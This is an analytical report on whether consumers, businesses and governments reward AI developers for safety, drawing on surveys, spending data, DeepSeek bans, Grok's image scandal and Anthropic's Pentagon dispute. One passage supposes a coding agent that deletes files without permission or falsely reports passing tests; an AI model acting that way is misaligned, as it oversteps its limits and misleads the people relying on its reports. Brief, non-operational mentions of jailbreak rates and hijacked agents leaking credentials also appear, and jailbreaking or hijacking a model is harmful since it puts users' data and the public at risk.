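Consumers do less to protect their privacy than their stated concerns suggest. More than 80% of Zou's respondents worried about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they wrote, and knowing this predicted protective steps, such as deleting chat history, better than worry did. Some of the gap may therefore come from ignorance rather than indifference.

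Users in Zou's experiment valued freedom from human reviewers more than anything else on offer, yet Grok kept growing while xAI's staff were reading sexual conversations. Many of Grok's users probably didn't know about this, which may help explain the growth.

F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, found a similar gap. Among active users, 83.9% had at least two worries about chatbots but still used them at least weekly. Among people who did not use chatbots, 51.4% said that even a strong security guarantee would not change their minds. F-Secure sells security software, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the second figure.

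Pew Research Center's surveys suggest that pessimism about AI does not keep people from using it. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reported that 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, even though only 16% expected AI to benefit society. *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 60% of adults who never used chatbots cited lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited any other.

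The move from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026 is the clearest evidence that consumers will switch over a company's conduct. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some ChatGPT users called for a boycott after OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) estimated that Claude's American downloads grew 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, and that its app subscription revenue rose by about a quarter each day.

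Despite the wave of uninstalls, ChatGPT lost little of its audience. By Lee's estimate, it had only 2% fewer daily American users on 1 March than a week earlier, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. At that ratio, Claude's audience would double if one in 60 ChatGPT users moved to it. A boycott can therefore greatly increase a small rival's business with little effect on the large company.

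Claude was also rising in the App Store rankings for other reasons. It ranked 124th in Apple's American App Store on 28 January. 9to5Mac reported that it entered the top ten on 13 February, two weeks before the boycott, after a Super Bowl campaign about OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Lee also mentioned a new feature that made switching easier by letting people import their saved information from another assistant.

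Although the dispute was not about safety testing, it suggests that consumers act when an issue is simple and widely reported and a good free alternative is available. When a technical report shows a high jailbreak rate, consumers also have good free alternatives, but the issue is neither simple nor widely reported.

### A study that would measure the effect

Two registered experiments come close to what is needed, but neither registration mentions resistance to misuse. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, planned to ask about 5,000 American adults to choose between assistants that differ in provider, performance, access and price. Benedetti and Blasco (2026), in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, designed a similar experiment for 2,310 students in six European countries, with accuracy and privacy among the features.

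A better study would add it, and would vary separately what the company tested, what it published and how its model behaved. It could have three stages:

1. **Choices.** Participants choose between two assistants or neither. The assistants differ in price, ability, how often outside testers could jailbreak them, how often they refuse harmless requests, and whether the company published a system card. DeepSeek's results suggest realistic jailbreak rates, from about 4% to 86%. A random half of participants first read a short explanation of what a jailbreak can lead to, which would show how much of any indifference comes from not knowing.
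2. **Real money.** Participants try the assistants and then bid for a subscription. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a method that rewards honest bids. Participants named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants, and the researchers picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least its cost could buy it at cost, and nobody else could. Bidding too low risked missing a good deal, and bidding too high risked paying more than the subscription was worth to them.
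3. **Ordinary use.** A marketplace such as OpenRouter shows an independent safety score beside each model to a random half of its customers and records everyone's spending for six months. Both halves see the same models at the same prices, so a lasting difference in what they buy would come from the score.

The third stage would be the most convincing because customers would be spending their own money on their normal work, but it would also need the most people. If half of customers would normally choose the careless model and each makes one choice, detecting a fall to 45% takes about 1,600 customers in each group, and detecting a fall to 48% takes nearly 10,000. These figures assume the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

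A marketplace trial would miss people who use only consumer apps. It would also measure the effect of an easily visible safety score, which most buyers do not have today. Comparing customers who see the score with those who don't would show how much of the lack of market pressure for safety comes from poor information. If customers who see the score buy the model with minimal safeguards just as often, better labels alone are unlikely to make developers compete on safety.

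## Do business customers pay for safety?

Businesses pay to keep control of their data and probably for reliability. There is little evidence that they pay for thorough safety testing or for safeguards that protect people other than themselves. Anthropic now has more revenue than OpenAI, mostly from businesses, but it owes its lead more to Claude's coding ability than to its reputation for safety. American businesses pay DeepSeek very little, while xAI has gained business customers quickly despite Grok's safety record.

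### Why a company might care more than a consumer

A company that uses an AI model may have to pay for the model's mistakes. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot misinformed them about bereavement fares. If a shop's chatbot insults people, they blame the shop and may never have heard of the model's developer.

Companies also have more to lose from a leak. Employees paste contracts, source code and customer records into chatbots, and privacy law makes the company responsible for any personal data they contain. In the US government's tests, hijacked agents also passed on users' login details, which an attacker could use to get into a real company's systems.

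Before a large company buys a model, its security team typically asks where the supplier stores data, who can read it and how long the supplier keeps it, and its lawyers negotiate who pays if something goes wrong. These reviews deal mainly with risks to the buyer, and a bank that buys a model to summarise documents loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon.

Much of the spending also bypasses these reviews. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, surveyed about 500 decision-makers at US companies for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. They found that 27% of spending on AI applications started with individual users, nearly four times the share for ordinary software. Counting employees who pay with personal cards could bring that share close to 40%. When companies seriously considered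 an AI product, 47% of deals led to actual use, compared with 25% for ordinary online software, which doesn't suggest that security reviews stop many purchases.

Kharazian (2026) estimated in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, which provides company payment cards and expense software, and the estimate is based on its customers' payments. The sample includes about 85,000 businesses, so the top 1% is at most about 850. Most of these are technology, finance and technical services companies with venture capital funding. They have the expertise to compare models' safety, but many are also young and in a hurry.

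### Which developers businesses pay

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter. These totals include consumer subscriptions, which make up a larger share of OpenAI's revenue. Axios reported that Anthropic also counts sales through cloud partners in full and that OpenAI's usual figures do not, so the real gap is probably smaller.

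Surveys of business spending differ on which AI company leads. Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model access in 2025, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. But a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. Of the companies a16z surveyed, 78% used OpenAI's models in finished products or daily operations, and 44% used Anthropic's. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* pointed out that a16z has invested in OpenAI. The investor behind Tully and colleagues' survey had also invested in Anthropic.

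The different samples could explain the disagreement, even if neither source was biased. a16z surveyed 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, while Menlo's estimate also covered startups and counted only API use. Still, a16z's respondents expected Anthropic to receive 18% of spending in 2026, which now looks much too low.

Ramp avoids some of these problems because it uses payments, receipts and bills from more than 85,000 American businesses. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic first passed OpenAI in Ramp's figures in April 2026, when 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI.

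| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business use, mid-2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 32% | 25% | 20% | – | 1% |
| Share of API spending, 2025 (Tully and colleagues) | 40% | 27% | 21% | – | – |
| Businesses paying the company, September 2026 (Ramp) | 43.8% | 40.6% | – | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| Businesses paying the company, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | – | 6.3% | – |
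| Share of token spending, week ending 23 October 2026 (Ramp) | 60.5% | 35.1% | 1.9% | 2.2% | – |

The rows for businesses paying each company count a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that spends millions, and they leave out free use. They also cover only Ramp's customers, who may be more technical than the average American business.

The last row comes from a smaller group of Ramp customers and is weak evidence. It shows Anthropic's share rising 9.2 points in four weeks, yet Kharazian reported that token spending in October grew 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. Growth rates that low and similar could not have moved the shares so far, so the weekly figures must be volatile.

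### What businesses pay for Grok and DeepSeek

Grok's antisemitic posts did not stop businesses from signing up with xAI. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* reported that the share of businesses paying xAI rose from 0.6% to 1.5% in July 2025, the month of the posts. xAI also released Grok 4 that month, which may explain the increase. By October 2026, the share was 6.3%.

The October figure includes a one-month jump of 2.2 points, which made SpaceXAI (xAI's current name) the fastest-growing developer in the index. Part of the jump could come from Cursor, a popular coding tool that SpaceX has bought, if Ramp now counts Cursor with Grok. Kharazian credited strong coding products and the Grok Bot agent, and suggested that the company could follow Anthropic's path.

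Even after this growth, about seven times as many businesses pay Anthropic as pay SpaceXAI. Some companies may have ruled Grok out over its behaviour. But xAI also started selling to businesses later than Anthropic, and its sales rose while testers found that Grok 4.5 was cheap to jailbreak.

About 0.3% of the American businesses in Ramp's data pay DeepSeek directly. This figure leaves out companies that run its models themselves or get them from another supplier. Menlo Ventures (2025) avoided this gap by asking companies which models they used, and found that DeepSeek accounted for only 1% of business use in mid-2025, compared with 9% for Meta's Llama models, which are also open-weight.

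Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) used payments to platforms that offer many developers' models as a rough measure of demand for Chinese and open-weight models. In June 2026, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used such platforms. By August it was 6.4%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The true figure for open-weight models may be lower, because the platforms also sell closed models, or higher, because the measure misses businesses that run models on their own computers.

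DeepSeek's lead on OpenRouter, one such platform, therefore reflects the choices of a small and unusual group. The median business using these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business that paid for AI. Of the businesses using these platforms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They seem to use cheap models for some tasks and a better-known supplier for others, so they can buy from DeepSeek without trusting it with everything.

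### Does Anthropic's lead come from safety or from coding?

The best survey evidence that safety matters to business customers is from 2024. Willison (2024) quotes a Menlo Ventures report on why businesses had moved to a new language model. The most common reasons were security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%).

"Security and safety" narrowly ranked first, but that answer combined two different concerns, since respondents could have chosen it whether they worried about leaked files or jailbreaks. According to the same report, some companies moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it had become the best-performing model available.

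The following year, Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) gave more weight to performance, concluding from a survey of 150 technical leaders that it dictates which supplier businesses choose. In December 2025, Tully and colleagues attributed Anthropic's rise to coding, where they estimated its share at 54%, compared with 21% for OpenAI. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it would have had good reason to credit the company's safety if its data had supported that.

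The timing also suggests that coding ability drove Anthropic's growth. Anthropic had made safety its main selling point since its founding, but its share of business spending was only 12% in 2023. That share rose to 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead in coding in June 2024. Anthropic's reputation for safety changed much less over those years than its models' ability did.

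If safety were the main attraction, Anthropic should also do well outside coding, for example in customer service, where a bad answer reaches the public directly. Menlo's estimates allow a rough check. Let *c* be the part of business spending on models that goes to coding, and let *a* and *o* be Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares of everything else. Then:

0.40 = 0.54*c* + *a*(1 − *c*)

0.27 = 0.21*c* + *o*(1 − *c*)

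The two companies have equal shares of spending outside coding when *c* is about 0.39. If coding took half of all spending, Anthropic would have 26% of the rest and OpenAI 33%. Menlo did not publish *c*, but Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. That figure comes from a different year and sample, so it cannot simply replace *c*, but it suggests that OpenAI may have been ahead outside coding.

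*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Anthropic's share prospectus says businesses choose Claude partly because Anthropic builds it to follow written rules about safety and honesty. It also warns that businesses may hold back because of confident wrong answers, changing usage limits, and the retirement of models they depend on, all of which are reliability problems for the buyer.

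Safety and coding ability partly overlap. A coding agent that deletes files without permission or falsely reports that its tests passed is both less safe and less useful. Training a model to follow instructions and report honestly can fix both problems. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between safety work and appealing to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Some of Claude's success in coding may therefore come from Anthropic's safety research.

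SpaceXAI's growth is a reason to doubt that safety does much to attract business customers. If a company with an F in the AI Safety Index can win business customers with its coding products, a strong safety programme is not necessary. But SpaceXAI is still much smaller than Anthropic, and large companies may demand more from it as it grows.

Good safety practices also did not keep Anthropic's growth from slowing when customers liked its models less. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing 144% in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a period of weaker practical quality in the models, an impressive new model from OpenAI, and data retention issues with Claude Fable. Quality was probably not the only cause, since any company would find it hard to repeat 144% growth in a quarter.

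### How cloud companies made R1 easier to buy

Businesses could soon use R1 without dealing with DeepSeek. Microsoft added the model to its Azure cloud service on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released it, and Amazon followed the next day. DeepSeek's licence allowed them to copy the model's files to their own data centres and sell access to it.

Customers' requests then went to Microsoft or Amazon, often under an existing contract, and never reached DeepSeek. This removed the main worry about sending data to China. The host could also filter requests and answers. Microsoft said it had tested R1 for safety, and it turned on its content filter by default, although customers could opt out. Amazon recommended that customers add its filter, Guardrails.

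With filters like these, a business using a hosted copy of R1 could avoid much of the model's risk, but not all of it. DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests showed that filters can make a large difference, though a host's filter may work better or worse than DeepSeek's. A filter that screens for harmful text also will not necessarily stop an attacker from hijacking an agent with an ordinary-looking instruction.

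Some hosts changed DeepSeek's R1 model. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions on topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity evidently thought its customers cared about censorship, which affected the answers they received.

Third-party hosting weakens the pressure on DeepSeek to make its models safer. When a buyer wants a safer R1, the host adds a filter and keeps the revenue. DeepSeek doesn't lose a sale, so it doesn't learn that a safer model could have won one. Hosts would save some work if the original model were safer, and they could favour more careful developers. But they were selling R1 within ten days of its release, so the lack of published safety results did not delay them for long.

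The hosted copies show that some businesses would pay for more control over their data. Amazon charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens for R1, about two and a half times DeepSeek's own prices. A company that used a billion tokens of each kind a month would have paid about $4,000 more per month. Some of that extra money paid for faster or more dependable service and the convenience of an existing account, rather than safety.

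### Why companies blocked DeepSeek and delayed Grok

Bloomberg reported at the end of January 2025 that hundreds of companies had blocked DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its surge in popularity. The security company Armis said about 70% of its customers had asked to block it, and another, Netskope, said 52% of its customers were blocking the site completely. Companies that buy security software are more cautious than most, so these percentages would be lower among businesses in general.

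Armis said the main reason for the blocks was fear that data would leak to the Chinese government, along with weak privacy protection. The best-known jailbreak results were only just appearing at the time, so they cannot explain most of the blocks. In this case, many businesses rejected a free, capable product because they thought it was unsafe for them.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company did not allow employees to use DeepSeek's app, because their data might go to China and Chinese propaganda might influence the answers. But Microsoft was selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model at the time. Smith said Microsoft had altered the model to remove harmful side effects, but did not explain how.

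Microsoft's handling of Grok is the clearest example of a company hesitating over a model's behaviour. Microsoft offered Grok 3 to its cloud customers in May 2025, but according to The Verge, it was more cautious with Grok 4 after Grok's antisemitic posts. It did eventually sell Grok 4, but announced general access only at the end of September, more than two months after xAI released the model. xAI probably lost some sales as a result. A host has more reason than most customers to be careful, since one offensive model could embarrass it in front of thousands of buyers.

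Politics has had less visible effect on Grok's business sales. Kharazian noted that investors marked down SpaceXAI after Democrats did well in the November 2026 elections, because of Musk's ties to the Trump administration. But there was no sign in Ramp's data that businesses would stop buying SpaceXAI's products for political reasons.

### Do businesses pay extra for the safety leader?

If businesses valued Anthropic's safety practices highly, Anthropic might be able to charge more than its rivals for similar work. Ramp's customers have not paid it a steady premium. In the week ending 25 September 2026, they paid an average of $0.73 per million tokens for Anthropic's models, 9% less than the $0.80 they paid for OpenAI's. Four weeks later they paid $0.61 for Anthropic's, 33% more than the $0.46 they paid for OpenAI's. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's relative safety changed during that month.

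These averages also depend on which models people choose. A company that moves routine work to a small, cheap model lowers the average price even if no list price changes. A proper test would compare similar models on the same tasks.

Anthropic has had to compete on price like its rivals. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or roughly 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Ramp reported in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that some businesses had set cheaper models as the default for all their staff. Anthropic's reputation may still help it keep customers at a given price, but the published figures cannot show this.

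Suppliers can also lose business customers by being cautious. Tully and colleagues found that new companies had won 91% of spending on AI applications in finance and operations software, because the need for accuracy slowed established companies such as Intuit. Buyers did not wait for the more careful suppliers, even though mistakes in this field are expensive. The spending was still small, however, and accounting software differs from a general-purpose model.

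The strongest evidence that businesses act on safety is that many companies blocked DeepSeek's app over concerns about data. The evidence on reliability is weaker because buyers who want a reliable model also want a capable one. Microsoft includes filters against offensive or harmful answers by default, which suggests they matter, but that doesn't show how much customers would pay for them. No published spending figures show businesses paying more because a developer tested for dangerous abilities, published a system card, or made a model harder for strangers to misuse.

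## What have governments done, as buyers and as regulators?

Government responses to Grok's weak safeguards have cost xAI more than customer responses have, although by late 2026 the known cost was small compared with the company's spending. More governments acted against DeepSeek, but mainly because it stores data in China, so better safeguards would not have prevented this. The US government kept buying from xAI after both of Grok's best-known failures. It stopped buying from Anthropic because Anthropic wanted limits on the military's use of Claude.

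### Bans and limits on DeepSeek

Most restrictions on DeepSeek apply only to government staff. A few countries also made it harder for the public to get the app, for privacy reasons. The table draws on Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026), a list that Reuters compiled. All the measures date from 2025.

| Country | Official use | Public use | Reason given |
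|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ban on government devices (February) | – | Security |
| Taiwan | Ban in government departments (February) | – | Security, censorship, data reaching China |
| South Korea | Temporary block at the industry ministry (February) | No new downloads from mid-February to late April | Security; data protection |
| India | Finance ministry asked staff to avoid DeepSeek and ChatGPT (February) | – | Confidential documents |
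| Czech Republic | Ban in public administration (July) | – | Data security |
| Netherlands | Ban for civil servants (July) | Privacy regulator urged caution (January) | Policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes; data collection |
| Italy | – | Block on the app (January) | Too little information on use of personal data |
| Germany | – | Request that Apple and Google remove the app (June) | Data safety |

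In the United States, individual agencies and states banned DeepSeek. The agency that runs the Pentagon's networks blocked it in January 2025 after reports that staff had used it on department devices, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*. Texas banned it from state devices because of data collection and the risk that the Chinese Communist Party would infiltrate critical infrastructure, as OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025) reported. Virginia, New York, Iowa and other states followed. The Trump administration also considered barring all Americans from DeepSeek's services, but Reuters' list nine months later included no such ban.

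South Korea let downloads resume after about ten weeks. Reuters reported no end to the bans in Australia, Taiwan, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands or Italy as of 7 January 2026.

None of the governments on Reuters' list of those restricting DeepSeek gave jailbreaks or missing safeguards as its reason, although evidence of these problems was available by early 2025. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published then by the Washington think tank CSIS, cited a Cisco test in which DeepSeek blocked none of the harmful prompts, while GPT-4o blocked 86% and Google's Gemini 64%. CSIS suggested that governments afraid of angering Beijing could ban all models that failed to take safety into account, wherever they came from. The governments on Reuters' list instead restricted DeepSeek by name.

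The US Commerce Department also acted before it had its own safety results. By March 2025, its bureaus had told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. The department's testers published their findings on jailbreaks and hijacked agents about six months later.

Italy's competition authority came closest to regulating the behaviour of DeepSeek's model. It investigated whether the company had failed to warn users that the model's answers might be false, and closed the case when the company accepted binding commitments. The case did not cover how the model handled dangerous requests.

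These bans gave DeepSeek little reason to improve its safeguards. Even if R1 had resisted jailbreaks as well as Claude did, DeepSeek would still have stored users' data in China, and the same governments would probably have banned the app.

### The response to Grok's images

Grok's image scandal is a better test of whether governments punish weak safeguards, because governments objected to what the model produced. Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok in January 2026. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia at the start of February, after X promised better safeguards.

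Apple and Google could have done more damage by removing Grok from their app stores, which would have cut off most new phone users just as Grok's downloads were surging. Three Democratic senators asked them to remove both Grok and X, but the companies kept both apps. Molla noted that Apple had removed the social network Tumblr in 2018 over sexualised images of children, and that both companies had removed smaller apps that generated sexually exploitative images.

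Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three weeks later it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explained that the law limits Ofcom's power to investigate illegal images made by stand-alone chatbots. Ofcom could investigate how images spread on X, but had little power over Grok's own app and website, where xAI had restricted the image tool least.

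Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October it had made no finding against X and imposed no fine. Ofcom had discovered that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age, a fault that X fixed, but this was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Tests by Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

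**The European Union.** The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had still not reached a decision on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) wrote *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle studied the three annual risk reports that X had published as the law required, and found that none of them mentioned Grok, the product that caused the scandal. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

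Privacy regulators and prosecutors opened further cases. In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) began an inquiry into whether X had handled Europeans' personal data lawfully. The maximum fine is 4% of global turnover. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that French authorities raided X's Paris offices as part of a criminal investigation. Vergnolle cites a report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

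The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, before the scandal, for other matters, including X's paid verification badges. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026. It applies to every developer, so a company that blocks such images no longer risks losing European users to a rival that lawfully offers them. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve more than vigorous enforcement of the old ones.

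**American states and cities.** In January 2026, 35 attorneys general from both parties demanded that X do more to stop the nonconsensual, sexually explicit images (DC Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). Baltimore sued in March, seeking civil penalties and a court order (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November.

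*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general argues Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. He also argues that limiting image generation to paying users did not stop the abuse and only made it profitable. xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

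The lawsuits add little evidence about why Grok grew in January, because both states rely heavily on news reports. Both suits use consumer protection law, and Virginia argues in part that the companies misled the public about their safeguards. A developer that made no promises about safety would be harder to sue on those grounds, so such cases may encourage companies to improve their safeguards but also to say less about them.

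### How large are the sums?

As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, only partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That equals about 65% of the $813 million in revenue its AI business earned in the third quarter of 2025.

A year later, the reserve was much smaller relative to the AI business. In the third quarter of 2026, that business had $7.56 billion in revenue and made $16.4 billion in capital investments, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The reserve equals 7% of that quarter's revenue, or three days of its capital investment. It would be a larger share of Grok's own revenue, because the total also includes computing leases and the coding tool Cursor, according to Gerut's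 *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, plus any profits from the violations. It would have to prove 212,000 violations to reach $530 million in penalties. Grok's account posted about 160,000 sexualised images a day in early January. But the state's case concerns its own consumers, and a court might count each misleading statement rather than each image.

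A possible fine adds a term to the earlier comparison between *m* × *n*, the yearly profit on customers who leave, and *C*, the yearly savings from carelessness. Let *F* be the size of a fine and *p* the probability of having to pay it in a given year. Carelessness is then a bad bargain if

*m* × *n* + *p* × *F* > *C*.

In the earlier example, the careless company was still $30 million a year better off when 2% of its customers left. A possible fine of $100 million would outweigh that gain only if the chance of paying it were above 30%. Ofcom had not fined X after nine months, and the Commission had not fined it over Grok after ten, so a developer might reasonably put the chance lower.

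Yet basic precautions may also be cheap. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Hiring another 100 at $500,000 each for a year would have cost xAI $50 million, less than a tenth of SpaceX's legal reserve. By that comparison, xAI may have lost money by neglecting safety even if no customer left. But salaries are only part of the cost of safeguards, which might also have put off some of January's new users.

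### Grok's government contracts

The US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI on 14 July 2025, six days after the company's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in posts on X. The contract was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling that summer. The department had probably chosen xAI before the posts appeared, so the timing shows only that the posts did not change its decision.

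The posts seem to have delayed xAI's sales to civilian agencies. WIRED reported that the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, dropped xAI from a planned announcement after the posts, and that the White House later told it to add the company back. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements in August to offer their chatbots to agencies for $1. xAI reached its own in late September, at 42 cents per agency for 18 months. At those prices, the delay of about six weeks cost xAI hardly any revenue, though it gave rivals more time to win over federal employees.

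The image scandal did not visibly delay the Pentagon's adoption of Grok. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would soon be running on the department's networks. He said in the same speech that he wanted models without constraints that limited lawful military uses. In February, xAI agreed to let the department use Grok in classified systems for any lawful purpose.

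Musk's political connections could clearly have influenced the decision to buy Grok, and other governments might have treated xAI differently. But this buyer had enough expertise to test Grok thoroughly, and it regarded some limits on a model as defects.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic lost its Defense Department business over the terms of use. It signed its $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department later insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

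In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the department's demand. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that mass domestic surveillance by AI is incompatible with democratic values. He supported many other military uses, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

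The Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios observed in response that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority accepted that keeping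 Claude in the department's systems could be a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

The contract's full $200 million equalled about 14% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter when the company signed it, but only about 1.2% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic probably lost more from contractors that stopped using Claude and from cautious buyers elsewhere than from the contract itself. But Claude also rose to the top of the App Store and gained subscribers. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the new customers were worth more than the lost ones.

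The dispute is evidence for and against the race to the top. Many consumers rewarded a company for accepting a loss on principle, but one of the world's largest buyers punished it for the same decision and had a replacement within hours.

OpenAI's next step is the best evidence for the theory. On 2 March, after a weekend in which many people uninstalled ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company had rushed the deal. Within days of losing those users, OpenAI added wording against the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, which moved it towards the position of the rival they preferred. But OpenAI's own employees and the press had also criticised the deal, so the lost users may not have been the main reason for the change.

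Even if customers did force that change, it concerned what the Pentagon could do with a model, not how carefully OpenAI tested it. Anthropic's demands would not have made Claude harder to jailbreak or expanded its system card. Amodei's point about unreliable weapons does depend on how models behave, but the department did not break with Anthropic over test results. Anthropic had loosened its own safety policy a few days earlier, narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, but consumers still flocked to Claude.

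In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Trump administration ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including some Anthropic staff, over a jailbreak. Anthropic turned the model off for everyone. It said officials had given it verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the same technique might work on other companies' models. The Wall Street Journal reported that the order followed warnings from Amazon, whose researchers had got around some of Fable's restrictions.

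A month later, FAR.AI's testers found Fable 5 far harder to jailbreak than Grok 4.5. Officials probably worried more about Fable because it was so capable. A closely related Anthropic model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. A government that thinks this way will be strictest with the most capable models and may overlook a careless developer whose models are less capable.

### How much of the penalty came from law?

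DeepSeek faced no clear penalty for weak safeguards, either under the law or from customers. Governments and companies that banned the app were mostly worried about where the data went.

Most of the visible penalty for Grok came from law and politics. The known penalties from buyers are Microsoft's delay of about two months in selling Grok 4, the six-week delay with civilian agencies, and the loss of an unknown number of users. Two countries temporarily closed their markets to Grok, and SpaceX has set aside part of $530 million for complaints about the images. Political pressure probably also pushed xAI to restrict its image tool.

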